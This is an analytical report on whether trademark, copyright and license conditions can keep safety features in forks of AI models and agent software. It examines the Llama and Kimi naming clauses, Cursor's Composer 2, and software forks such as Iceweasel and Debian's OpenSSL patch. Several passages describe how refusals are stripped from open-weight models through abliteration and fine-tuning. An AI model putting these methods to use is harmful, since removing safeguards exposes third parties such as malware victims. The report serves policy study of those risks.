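# Can Trademark and License Conditions Keep Safety Properties Intact in Forks of AI Models and Agent Software?

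## Forks, safety properties and the rights a publisher keeps

A fork is a separately maintained copy of a computer program or an AI model, usually a modified one. When a publisher releases the original openly, anyone may make a fork and decide what to keep. That freedom is the main purpose of open release, but it also means that a fork can lose a feature meant to prevent harm while everything else still works. For example, a chatbot may stop refusing to help with weapons, or a coding assistant may stop asking before it runs a command. Publishers cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, so some use the law to keep control of the product's name, or license the product on terms that rule out certain uses or changes.

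Programmers use the word "fork" loosely. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the hard fork, which develops into distinct software, from the social fork, a personal copy that a contributor makes to propose a change to the original. By its count, more than 40 percent of the repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub are forks of one sort or the other. Few are developed independently. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,000 popular projects with 5.8 million forks between them and found 3,820 forks with recent activity, stars from at least ten users and at least 100 changes of their own. A fork of that kind has its own maintainers and users, who may never look at the original.

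AI models can be forked too. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its license says about use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their training data and training code stay private. It adds that a publisher can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

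Someone who changes a model's weights makes a derivative model, usually by fine-tuning (further training on new examples), merging two models, quantizing (storing the numbers less precisely so that the model fits a smaller machine) or attaching an adapter (a small set of extra weights). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The tree that starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 descend directly from IBM's model. The other 128 were made from other derivatives, and their makers may have had no dealings with IBM.

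### Where a safety property sits, and how a copy loses it

A safety property is any feature meant to prevent harm. Some are in the model's weights. For example, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that training too. Others are in the code around the model, such as a filter that screens its output, a sandbox that limits what an agent program can access, or a prompt that asks the user's permission. Someone making a fork can easily leave out that code. Tse and colleagues observe that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable or bypass an add-on filter, though they think such filters still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated abusers.

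A safety property can also depend on a default setting or a page of documentation. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode that blocks automatic execution of code and disables AI agents. This protection is on by default, according to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* page. Cursor, an AI coding program built on a fork of the same editor, includes the feature but turns it off by default, according to Cursor's *Agent Security* page. Users who never change the settings therefore don't get the protection. Cursor does ask for approval before its agent runs a terminal command, which provides some of the same protection. Anyone drafting a legal term to cover such a change would have to decide whether the fork lost a safety property or replaced it with another.

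Many forks lose safety properties because someone removes them deliberately. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes abliteration, a technique in which a user finds the directions in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses them. This once took working knowledge of how such models are built, but in late 2025 a free tool, Heretic, reduced it to a single command. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original safety-stripped models on Hugging Face by March 2026.

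People can also remove a model's refusals unintentionally. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to more than 52 percent, even when the examples were chosen to conflict as little as possible with the safety training. A hobbyist who wants a better recipe assistant could do this without noticing, and an organization that adopts the resulting model may not repeat the original safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) aims to measure this supply-chain risk.

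Forks can also lose safety properties through neglect. Cursor and Windsurf, another AI coding program forked from Visual Studio Code, both contain the browser engine Chromium. OX Security's *The Curse of the Fork When Patching Is Not Trivial* reported that their copies of Chromium were six major releases old, while Visual Studio Code kept its own copy current. The firm counted at least 94 known flaws published since the last update and built a working attack on one of them. Although nobody had removed a protection, the fixes made to the original had not reached the forks. Such neglect is common in ordinary software. Lefeuvre and colleagues checked 195 suspected cases in popular forks by hand and judged 135 of them to be serious flaws, already known and still unpatched.

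### Copyright license, contract, trademark

Copyright covers the work itself, such as the text of a program. The American statute, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, gives the owner the exclusive right to copy the work, prepare derivative works from it, distribute copies, and authorize others to do the same. A copyright license gives that authorization, and an open-source license gives it to everyone in advance. Because copying without permission is unlawful, the owner can sue anyone who goes beyond the license, including a stranger who never agreed to it, and can ask a court to stop the copying. But copyright protects only the form of expression. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *What are Patents, Trademarks, Servicemarks, and Copyrights?* explains that copyright in a written description of a machine prevents others from copying the description but not from building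 the machine. Likewise, a programmer who writes a new agent from scratch, without the permission prompt, does not infringe the first publisher's copyright.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but it can cover things that copyright does not. For instance, a user can promise never to use a model for surveillance, and the publisher can demand performance or compensation if the user breaks that promise. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the need for agreement to acceptable use policies, the lists of forbidden uses that some developers publish beside their models. An open-source license works as a one-sided grant and needs no signature, whereas an acceptable use policy needs the user's consent or something that courts treat as equivalent. American courts have generally been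 skeptical of terms that a website merely links to.

A trademark protects a name or logo as a sign of where a product comes from. USPTO's *What is a trademark?* explains that the owner has rights only in the mark's use with particular goods or services, not in the word itself. The owner can require a modified version to drop the name, or allow the name only on products that meet a standard, but cannot require the product itself to stay unchanged. Producing OSS's *Trademarks*, a chapter in a handbook for open-source projects, gives the example of the Debian project, which wanted to ship a slightly altered Firefox browser. Mozilla, the browser's publisher, refused to let Debian use the name, so Debian called its version Iceweasel and lawfully went on distributing nearly the same code.

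A single license often combines a copyright permission, a few promises, and a paragraph that reserves the name. If someone breaks a term, the publisher's options depend on which of the three the term falls under.

### What a legal condition would have to achieve

The case for legal conditions starts from the fact that publishers have few other controls after release. Tse and colleagues note that the developer can no longer gate access, monitor how people use the model or roll the release back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove. A legal term takes little effort to add and can accompany the files wherever they go. Chae and colleagues argue that publishers neglect this option. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 61.4 percent carried permissive open-source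 licenses, which grant rights so broad that a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with them. Chae and colleagues want publishers to use documentation to inform users, a use policy to set norms, and a license written for AI models to give the policy legal force.

That is a reasonable ambition. For a condition to actually keep a safety property in the forks, however, five things have to be true at once:

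1. The publisher holds a legal right over what people copy.
2. The condition concerns the safety property itself, and not only a name or a use.
3. The condition reaches every later recipient.
4. Someone can see breaches.
5. Someone acts on them, and acting removes the unsafe copies or restores the property.

Ownership of program code is rarely in doubt, but ownership of model weights is uncertain because an automated process produces them and copyright protects human authorship.

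A license that restricts how a model is used may not protect its safeguards. If the license forbids using the model to write malware, someone who strips out the refusals and publishes the result may still comply, even though they have made malware easier for everyone else to write. A safeguard clause closes that gap by making removal of the protection itself a breach, but safeguards can also be lost by accident. If the clause forbids only deliberate removal, it doesn't cover a hobbyist who accidentally removes the refusals while fine-tuning a recipe assistant. If it requires refusals to work after fine-tuning, many people will breach it without knowing. Neglect is harder still to address, because a fork that never removed anything can satisfy a duty to leave the safeguards alone. Only a duty to keep up with the original's fixes would help, and that is far more work for a volunteer maintainer.

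In IBM's Granite family tree, a term that bound only the people who downloaded from IBM would cover 18 of 146 derivatives. Publishers use flow-down clauses to reach later recipients. These clauses require each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next, but they work only if each recipient complies. Tse and colleagues report that use restrictions do not reliably survive when people re-upload derivatives.

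How easily a publisher can detect a breach depends heavily on what the condition forbids. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Scanning software can detect that a product contains licensed code, but it is much worse at showing how people use it, and the publisher has no record of what a model does on a private computer. Many people who strip refusals from models advertise the fact, so 10a Labs was able to find its thousands of models largely by searching for keywords. This suggests that breaches of a safeguard clause are easier to detect than breaches of a ban on uses, though only in copies that someone publishes.

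Acting on a breach is probably the hardest part. 10a Labs found that other users had repackaged each safety-stripped model 2.4 times on average, in different formats and under different accounts, and that copies also sat on separate sites such as Ollama, a registry of models that people can run on their own computers. Getting the first upload taken down therefore removes only one of several copies. Restoring the safety property is harder than removing a copy. A court can order a company to stop distributing a model, but that doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

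### Informing and deterring

A naming rule or license that fails to prevent unsafe forks may still do some good, so it should not be judged by the five premises alone. Users who see an unfamiliar name may learn that the original publisher does not vouch for that version. A careful company may hesitate to violate the condition even though nobody would have caught it. Claims that a condition informs or deters are weaker than the claim that it prevents unsafe forks, and they need different evidence.

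To show that a condition prevents unsafe copies, a researcher would count those still available, including mirrors, after the condition took effect or was enforced, and compare that number with the number for similar models without the condition. To show that a name informs users, the researcher could offer people the same fork under the original's name and under a new one, and see whether they expect different protections or choose differently. One case suggests that a new name may not inform users much. Zhu and colleagues describe tokio-tar, a widely used fork of a library for unpacking archive files, which its maintainers had in effect abandoned. It never received the fix for a serious flaw, and many users kept relying on it with no warning that maintenance had lapsed. The fork had always had its own name, so users could see that it was a different product, but not what it lacked.

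The claim that license restrictions deter misuse has more support in expert opinion than in data. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for AI developers, says that licenses with use restrictions may keep commercial firms from uses outside the permitted scope, but considers them better suited to establishing norms than to serving as binding contracts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited. If the allegation is right, the ban did not deter that user, but a military beyond the practical reach of an American company's lawyers was always unlikely to be deterred. The case reveals little about whether commercial firms chose other models because of the license. Such decisions leave no public record, so the evidence would have to come from asking firms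 directly, or from comparing what identifiable companies and anonymous users do with similar models under different licenses. That comparison would need care, because publishers who write strict licenses may also train and document their models differently.

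## What a trademark owner can demand of a modified version

As the Iceweasel case showed, a trademark lets its owner object to a fork's name but not to its code. The objection usually rests on a likelihood of confusion, meaning that people will probably mistake who made a product or who stands behind it. Model Trademark Guidelines, a template that open-source projects can adapt into their own policies, bars anyone from presenting a modified version as the original software, because people would expect the features they get when they download it from the project. Those features include safety properties, so if a company removed the permission prompt from a coding agent and shipped the result under the original name and logo, the publisher would have a plausible case. But the company could end the dispute by changing the name, without restoring the prompt.

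### Saying what a fork is based on

The owner cannot object to every mention of the name. Two American newspapers ran telephone polls on which member of the pop group New Kids on the Block was the most popular, and the group sued them for using its name. Judge Kozinski (1992), in *The New Kids on the Block v. Gannett Satellite Information Network, Inc*, ruled for the newspapers and set out when a business may use a mark to refer to the owner's product. Lawyers call this nominative use. The product must be hard to identify without the mark, the user may take only as much of the mark as is needed to identify the product, and the user may do nothing that suggests sponsorship or endorsement. In an earlier case, the same court had let an independent garage advertise that it repaired Volkswagens, since it could hardly describe its business otherwise.

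The maintainer of a fork similarly needs to name the original program. In 2004 a contributor to the legal mailing list of Debian, a project that packages open-source programs into an operating system, gave an example of lawful wording in *Mozilla Firefox's icon and trademark*: "Debian Iceweasel -- Based on the Mozilla Firefox code". The Guidelines also allow a truthful statement that one program derives from another, but not use of the logo, because people can usually understand the statement without it. By the same reasoning, someone who publishes a safety-stripped model can probably name the model it came from, as long as the description is true and does not imply approval. This also helps users, who otherwise would not know which model they were running.

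### Altered goods under the original name

Some altered products may keep the original's name. The leading American case is Champion Spark Plug Co. v. Sanders (1947). A firm reconditioned used Champion spark plugs and resold them with the word "Champion" still on them, adding "Renewed" in small letters that were sometimes almost illegible. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only the remedy was in dispute, not whether the firm had infringed the trademark. The trial court had ordered the firm to remove the name. The appeals court let the name stay if the firm repainted the plugs and clearly stamped them "Repaired" or "Used", and the Supreme Court agreed. It reasoned that the reconditioned plugs might well be worse than new ones, but that this did not matter as long as buyers knew what they were getting.

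The Court left room for an exception when a repair is so extensive or so basic that the original name would be a misnomer, even with "used" or "repaired" added. The trial court's opinion in *Champion Spark Plug Co. v. Sanders* quotes an earlier appeals ruling that barred a different reconditioner from using the Champion name at all because its changes to the plugs were so radical.

It is unclear how a court would apply this to a fork, because neither ruling concerned software and a fork's maintainer distributes new copies, whereas a spark plug is a single object that its manufacturer has already sold. The publisher of a chat model might argue that refusals are so basic to the product that the name no longer fits a version without them. The maintainer of the safety-stripped fork could answer that the word "uncensored" in its title keeps people from being misled. Under the spark plug rule,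 that disclosure would count in the maintainer's favor, although it would not make the model any safer.

### Why the owner must control quality

A publisher could instead license the name only to forks that keep their safeguards. Trademark law permits this, but an owner who licenses a name has to control the quality of the products that carry it. Letting others use the name without this control is called naked licensing, and the owner can lose the trademark as a result.

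The Freecycle Network, a nonprofit that helps people give away unwanted goods, lost a case this way. In 2003 its founder emailed a new local group in Sunnyvale, California, that it could use the network's logo, but not for commercial purposes. Two years later the network ordered the group to stop using the name, and the group sued. Judge Callahan (2010), in *FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network*, asked whether the network had a contractual right to supervise the group, whether it had controlled quality in practice, and whether it could reasonably rely on the group's own controls. The network failed on all three points. The ban on commercial use had no bearing on the quality of the service. A later rule that listings must be free, legal and appropriate for all ages was not compulsory, and local groups interpreted it in different ways. The network also did not work closely enough with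 the group to justify leaving quality to it. The court held that the network had abandoned its trademarks.

Callahan noted that such cases are rare and that anyone alleging abandonment must meet a high standard of proof. Even so, a publisher takes a risk if it lets forks use its name on the understanding that they are safe but never examines one. The risk may be greater if its license requires derivative models to carry its name, as Meta's does for Llama. Tolerating a truthful "based on" is much less risky. In *Trademark Undefined Behavior*, an essay on names in open source, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell calls it a misconception that owners must attack every use of their marks or lose them.

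The Guidelines include a sample permission that lets a modified version keep the name if its changes are limited to translations, bug fixes, and switching existing features on or off. A project could check fairly easily whether a fork stays within those limits. But a fork that shipped with its permission prompt switched off would qualify, so a publisher who wants the prompt kept on would have to mention it specifically.

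### How licenses separate the code from the name

Most open-source licenses grant rights to the code but not to the project's name, which trademark law governs. The Apache License 2.0, which many AI models and agent programs use, gives no permission in Section 6 to use the licensor's names or marks, except as is reasonable and customary in describing the work's origin and reproducing its notice file. Mitchell quotes similar terms from other licenses and observes that no common open-source license gives up the trademark.

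Amazon's fork of the search program Elasticsearch shows that a trademark owner can force changes to a fork's branding without stopping its distribution. Amazon had to remove the branding of the original's publisher, Elastic, and called its version OpenSearch. Elastic sued over how Amazon presented the product to customers. According to Mitchell, the resulting settlement made Amazon use the word "Elasticsearch" less and its own brand more. Amazon continued to distribute the software.

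Some older licenses make a naming rule a condition of the copyright permission itself. The former license of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, barred derived products from being called "OpenSSL" or having the word in their names without written permission. Early versions of the Apache license had a similar rule, and clause 4 of the Open Source Definition allows such rules. Because the permission to copy depends on following the rule, the publisher can in principle treat a breach as copyright infringement, without having to prove that anyone was confused. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but it still covers only the name, so a maintainer who picks another name has complied in full.

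### Firefox and Iceweasel

The dispute between Mozilla and Debian shows how much a trademark owner can demand in return for the use of its name. In 2004 Mozilla's policy allowed the Firefox name only on unmodified code. Debian (2004) told Mozilla that it would certainly modify the browser, probably to fix bugs and to integrate it with the rest of the system. For a while Debian used the name without the logo, under what it took to be an agreement. In 2006 Mike Connor of Mozilla told Debian, in emails quoted in *Firefox Not Really Free?*, that distributors had to submit their changes for approval and had to use the name and the logo together or not at all. But Connor also wrote, in a passage quoted on an Arch Linux mailing list, that Debian was free to use any other name.

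Debian would not ship the Firefox logo because the artwork's copyright license was too restrictive for Debian's free software rules. Getting Mozilla to approve changes was probably the harder problem. Debian supports each release for years, but a developer explained in grep.be's *On Firefo^WIceWeasel* that Mozilla stopped issuing security fixes for a version after about half a year. Debian therefore had to produce its own fixes, and the developer doubted that Mozilla would let it call the result Firefox.

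Debian renamed its modified version of Firefox Iceweasel. *Facts about Debian and Mozilla® Firefox®*, by the browser's co-maintainer at Debian, puts Debian's changes to the code at 2,654 lines. Many made the browser work on more types of processor, and another turned off its built-in updater because Debian has its own. Users could correctly infer from the new name that Mozilla had not approved this version, but not which browser was safer. The two organizations disagreed about that. Debian was repairing versions that Mozilla no longer supported, while Mozilla thought it risky to take security fixes without other changes they might depend on.

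In 2010 Mike Hommey, the Debian maintainer who writes as glandium, again asked Mozilla for permission to use the Firefox name. His *Firefox trademark request for Debian* listed 107 changes to the software underlying the browser. Mozilla's staff asked whether users could control the data that a Debian bug-reporting tool collected about their browser. They also objected that downloading icons for the search box would contact outside websites in the background, and they wanted a missing image format restored, saying the trademark was "a brand promise". In effect, Mozilla was using the trademark to review the privacy and quality of somebody else's fork. But Mozilla also acknowledged that Debian could redistribute a modified version without issue if it turned the branding off, which took a single setting when building the program.

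Debian went back to the Firefox name in 2016. In *Bug#815006*, Connor (2016) wrote that Mozilla had always tried to allow changes that did not harm users' security, privacy or expectations of the browser. Wise (2016) had objected in the same discussion that a permission given only to Debian would break Debian's rule against special rights for itself. Another developer replied that other distributors could in theory get the same permission. The agreement came ten years after the renaming. Both organizations wanted the Firefox name on Debian's browser, and by then Hommey was working for Mozilla. Someone who anonymously uploads a model stripped of its safety properties has much less reason to negotiate.

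### Debian's faulty OpenSSL patch

Another of Debian's changes did serious damage, and Debian distributed the modified software under its original name, OpenSSL. OpenSSL uses random numbers to create encryption keys. In April 2006 a Debian user reported that a testing tool had found OpenSSL's random number code reading memory before the program had stored anything there. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) recounts that the Debian developer Kurt Roeckx traced the problem to two lines and asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing them. None of the few replies objected, and one, from an OpenSSL address, favored removal if it helped with debugging. Removing one of the lines was harmless, but removing the other severely weakened the random number generator.

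Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, explain what went wrong. OpenSSL keeps a pool of unpredictable data and regularly mixes more into it. After Debian's change, it mixed in the length of each new block of data but not the contents. The main thing that still varied between one run and the next was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program, and there were only 32,768 of those. The keys also depended on which of three types of computer had made them, and on whether a file of saved random data was present, missing under older versions of OpenSSL, or missing under newer ones. The total for each key size was therefore:

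32,768 process IDs × 3 types of computer × 3 file conditions = 294,912 possible keys

That is a little over 2 to the power of 18, so a 1,024-bit key, the usual size at the time, was about as hard to guess as a random 18-bit number. An attacker could generate the whole list in hours or days, look for a server's public key in it, and read off the matching private key. Many machines also had the same key. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes a company where more than half of the virtual machines running the affected Debian release shared a key, because the setup script generated it under the same process ID each time.

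Debian disclosed the flaw in May 2008. US-CERT (2008), the US government's computer emergency team, warned that any key made with the faulty OpenSSL package since September 17, 2006 might be vulnerable. Ubuntu and other systems built on Debian inherited the flaw. Installing the corrected software did not replace the old keys, so recovery was slow. Yilek and colleagues found 751 web servers with weak keys, and 30 percent of those vulnerable when the survey began still had them almost six months later. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) reports that 31,111 machines were still using such keys for remote login in 2013.

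OpenSSL's license already required written permission for a derived product to use the name. The clause could not have prevented the flaw, because even without permission Debian could have renamed the package and removed the same line of code. OpenSSL might have used the clause as a reason to inspect changes, as Mozilla did with its trademark. Edge thinks it very unlikely that the patch would have got into an official release if Roeckx had submitted it formally, so an inspection might well have caught the mistake. But someone at OpenSSL would have had to inspect the changes, and the project had not even made clear where developers should send questions about them.

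Yilek and colleagues could not tell from an OpenSSL version number whether a server had the faulty code, because only Debian's fork contained the error. A distinct name for the fork would have made affected installations easier for administrators and researchers to identify after the error was discovered. They would still have had to track down weak keys that people had copied to other systems, a danger mentioned in Debian's advisory, which Mondoo reproduces.

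### TeleMessage and Signal

Signal is an open-source messaging app with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages. A company called TeleMessage modified the app for government agencies and businesses that had to keep records of their communications, and sold it as TM SGNL. The fork could still exchange messages with ordinary Signal users, but it also sent a readable copy of each message to an archive server.

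In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into TeleMessage's systems and obtained customer data, including the contents of some messages. Shortly before the report, a press photograph had shown the American national security adviser, Mike Waltz, using TeleMessage's app. TeleMessage had advertised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive, but its own server held messages in readable form. Signal responded that it could not guarantee the privacy or security of unofficial versions of its app.

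Signal's warning was useful to anyone choosing between the two apps. It would have done less for TeleMessage's customers, who had chosen the fork because it kept copies, though they had reason to think the copies were better protected than they were. It did nothing for people using the official Signal app to talk to those customers, because they could not see that the fork was archiving the conversation. Since "SGNL" is "Signal" without the vowels, Signal might have been able to argue that the name confused users. If it had won, TeleMessage would have had to choose another name, but could have kept the archive server as it was.

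### When a name helps users

Defenders of naming conditions can reply that a trademark was never meant to make other people's products safe. Kozinski dates its main function to the Middle Ages, when a mark helped people trace defective goods to the craftsman responsible. On this view, a publisher has done enough if users can tell which version it vouches for, and they can decide for themselves whether to trust another.

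Requiring a fork to change its name works well when people choose software by name, know roughly what the original offers, and bear the risk themselves. A company comparing coding agents might see an unfamiliar name and ask what the fork's maintainer changed. A Debian user who wanted Mozilla's assurance could download Firefox from Mozilla instead of using Iceweasel, Debian's renamed version. If a maintainer wants to use the original name, the owner can ask for changes to the software, as Mozilla did.

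It is a weaker answer for a component such as OpenSSL, which usually arrives as part of a larger system. Most people who made weak keys had chosen Debian or Ubuntu and had never compared versions of an encryption library. It is weaker still when users want the safeguard removed. Someone who hopes to write malware with an AI model may search for the word "uncensored", so an honest name helps them find a fork that suits them, and the malware's victims have no part in that choice.

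## Naming rules for AI models and agent software

Mozilla kept its name off modified browsers that it had not approved. Meta's licenses for its Llama language models instead require anyone who publishes a derivative model to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, requires large businesses to show the model's name in their products. Some other AI developers restrict the use of their names, as Mozilla did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the developer of a popular agent program drop a name that sounded like Claude, and the agent project ZeroClaw bars forks from using its name as their own.

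### The Llama clause

Mitchell, in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, compares the April 2024 license with the one that replaced it three months later. Under the Llama 3 license, distributors had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and the name of a derivative model had to begin with "Llama 3". Llama 3.1 shortened these to "Built with Llama" and "Llama". Mitchell suggests that Meta may have dropped its own name to make Llama look more like a community project. The new license also removed a ban on using Llama's output to improve other language models. Developers may now train other models on that output, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama".

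Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) repeat these terms. Anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative of it, or a product that contains either must include a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a website, user interface, blog post, about page or in the product's documentation. The prefix rule covers anyone who uses Llama or its output to create or improve an AI model and then distributes that model or makes it available. A company that fine-tunes Llama and keeps the resulting model to itself doesn't have to rename it.

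Because "Llama" is Meta's trademark, the license has to let people use it. Section 5 says that Meta grants no trademark licenses, but makes an exception for using "Llama" solely as needed to comply with the prefix rule. Users must follow Meta's brand guidelines, and any goodwill (the name's reputation with customers) belongs to Meta. The exception doesn't mention the "Built with Llama" display, which presumably falls under a separate allowance for reasonable and customary use of the name in describing the model.

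Some developers thought the clause was too broad. In *llama3.1 license restrictions*, a post on the model's Hugging Face page, Araki imagines someone who fine-tunes Llama to correct grammar, uses it to correct a collection of texts, and trains a second model on the results. On Araki's reading, the second model's name must also begin with "Llama". Araki expected some developers to choose weaker models with more open licenses instead, and argued that the Apache license already secures credit less intrusively. If this reading is right, the prefix is also a poor guide to what a model contains, because the second model might have none of Meta's weights or safety training.

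### A safety-stripped model with Meta's brand

If someone downloads Llama 4, removes its refusals by abliteration and publishes the result, the license requires them to start the new model's name with "Llama". The license allows modification, and its naming clause makes no exception for changes that make the model more dangerous. The publisher could add a word such as "uncensored" after "Llama", but the clause doesn't require this. Choosing an unrelated name, as Debian did with Iceweasel, would breach the license.

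Meta might object to such a model on other grounds, since the license incorporates an acceptable use policy and Meta can terminate the license for any breach. The publisher must then delete the model and stop using it. But the license has no procedure for making a fork give up the name while it stays online, the outcome Mozilla's policy produced. If Meta complained that the name misled people, the publisher could answer that Meta's own license required the name. Meta might reply that its permission covers only uses that follow the brand guidelines, but this would help little unless the guidelines addressed the model's behavior as well as the presentation of the name.

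The prefix is useful for tracing safety flaws. When Debian weakened OpenSSL, investigators could not identify the affected copies by version number. If a researcher finds a flaw in Llama, a shared prefix makes it easier to find derivatives that may have inherited it, and their users are more likely to realize the warning may concern them. For this purpose, a model stripped of its safety properties should carry the name too. But a company choosing among models called "Llama" may mistake their shared ancestry for Meta's approval. Dropping "Meta" from "Meta Llama" may have reduced that risk a little.

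### Could Meta lose the Llama trademark?

It is an open legal question whether this arrangement amounts to naked licensing, the ground on which the Freecycle Network lost its trademarks. Meta has more written controls than the network did. Its brand guidelines and use policy are binding, and it can end the license of anyone who breaks them. But no term lets Meta inspect or test a derivative model or sets a quality standard for one. Anyone can accept the license without Meta's approval, so Meta may never learn that a particular fine-tuner exists. That makes it hard to argue that Meta could reasonably rely on the fine-tuner to control quality. A court would also consider what Meta does in practice, such as how often it objects to bad derivatives that use the name.

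Meta's best answer is probably that "Llama" at the start of a derivative's name only describes where the model came from, much as "based on Llama" would. People who understand it that way don't expect every such model to meet one standard, and a truthful description needs no trademark license. The license's wording weakens this argument, because Meta wrote the permission as a trademark license and claimed the goodwill for itself. Still, anyone challenging the mark would have to meet the high standard of proof that Callahan described in the Freecycle ruling.

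If Meta lost the trademark, it could no longer use trademark law to stop strangers from calling unrelated or malicious models "Llama". Licensees might still have to use the prefix, since the model's license requires it. Mitchell has asked fellow members of the Blue Oak Council, which publishes a permissive license for open source software, whether that license should include a clause in which contributors give up their exclusive rights in the project's name. Such a clause would remove any doubt that forks may use the name, but the project could no longer reserve it for versions that keep their safeguards.

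### Meta's newer licenses

Meta has not applied the Llama rule to all its later releases. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run on consumer hardware, came out on August 10, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its license as Apache 2.0, which does not require derivatives to take the original's name. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

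Without a prefix rule, a model's origin can disappear from its name. The Hugging Face user arpecious has published Optime-30B, a model whose page reproduces Meta's card for Muse Glimmer. Visitors who read the card can see the connection, but people who see only the name in a list of models cannot. Meta wrote a new Muse Model License for its larger Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, and does not mention a naming rule.

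### Kimi's display rule

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license, a short, permissive open-source license, with one paragraph added. The added paragraph, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License*, covers commercial products and services that use the model or a derivative of it. Those with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" in their interface. Products and services below both thresholds only have to keep the usual copyright and permission notice.

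Unlike Meta's rule, Moonshot's governs what customers see in a product and does not restrict the name of a derivative model. For example, a Hugging Face page titled Surge K2.7 reproduces the description of Kimi K2.6 under the new name, and a publisher below the thresholds can do that without breaching the display rule. Moonshot's license contains no trademark permission, although it requires large companies to show what is presumably Moonshot's mark. A court would probably treat that requirement as implying permission.

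In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Stefano Maffulli (2025) raised Moonshot's clause on an Open Source Initiative mailing list within days of the release. "Badgeware" is an older term for software whose license makes users display the publisher's name or logo. MiniMax, another AI developer, set a much stricter rule for its M2.7 model. According to the website BestHub, the license requires written authorization for commercial use as well as the words "Built with MiniMax M2.7". Requiring authorization at least gives a publisher a chance to ask commercial users about safeguards, which Moonshot's clause does not provide.

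### Cursor's Composer 2

The best-known dispute over the Kimi clause involved Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor launched on March 19, 2026 for its AI coding program. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented it as a new model from Cursor and did not name an outside base model.

Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn noticed an internal label in a response from Cursor's servers. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* gives the label as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part pointed to Kimi K2.5, a later version of Moonshot's model, and "rl" to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful output. BestHub reads "0317" as March 17, the date Cursor finished that training.

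A user then asked on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, whether Composer 2 was a fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 and, if so, why Cursor had not shown the name as the license required. The K2.5 license had the same thresholds as K2's, and Cursor seems to have been far above the revenue threshold. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* cites reported revenue of more than $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, about eight times the threshold.

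Moonshot did not take up the complaint. In a March 20 statement quoted by Willison, its Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to mention Kimi in the launch post. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* adds that Cursor promised to be clearer about the origins of future models. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 as well, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

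It is unclear whether Cursor breached the license. A copyright owner can offer the same work to different customers on different terms, so the partnership may have replaced or waived the display rule. Moonshot's statement did not discuss the rule. The episode shows that publicity can get a company to acknowledge a base model within about a day, but it is weak evidence that the clause had any effect.

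The clause also covered credit, not safety, so a company could remove every refusal from Kimi K2.5 and still comply by showing the model's name on the screen. The name might help a cautious customer look up safety tests of the base model, but those tests would be an uncertain guide to Composer 2, because further training can change how a model responds to harmful requests. According to Particle.news, Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute and Cursor's own training for the rest.

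Fynn's discovery depended on a revealing label. Cursor ran Composer 2 as a service, so outsiders had no weights to examine. If the label had been a random string, they would have had to infer the base model from its behavior, and Cursor could more easily have disputed the result. Users did not know which base model Cursor had used before the discovery, though Moonshot or Fireworks may have known.

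### The Kimi K3 license

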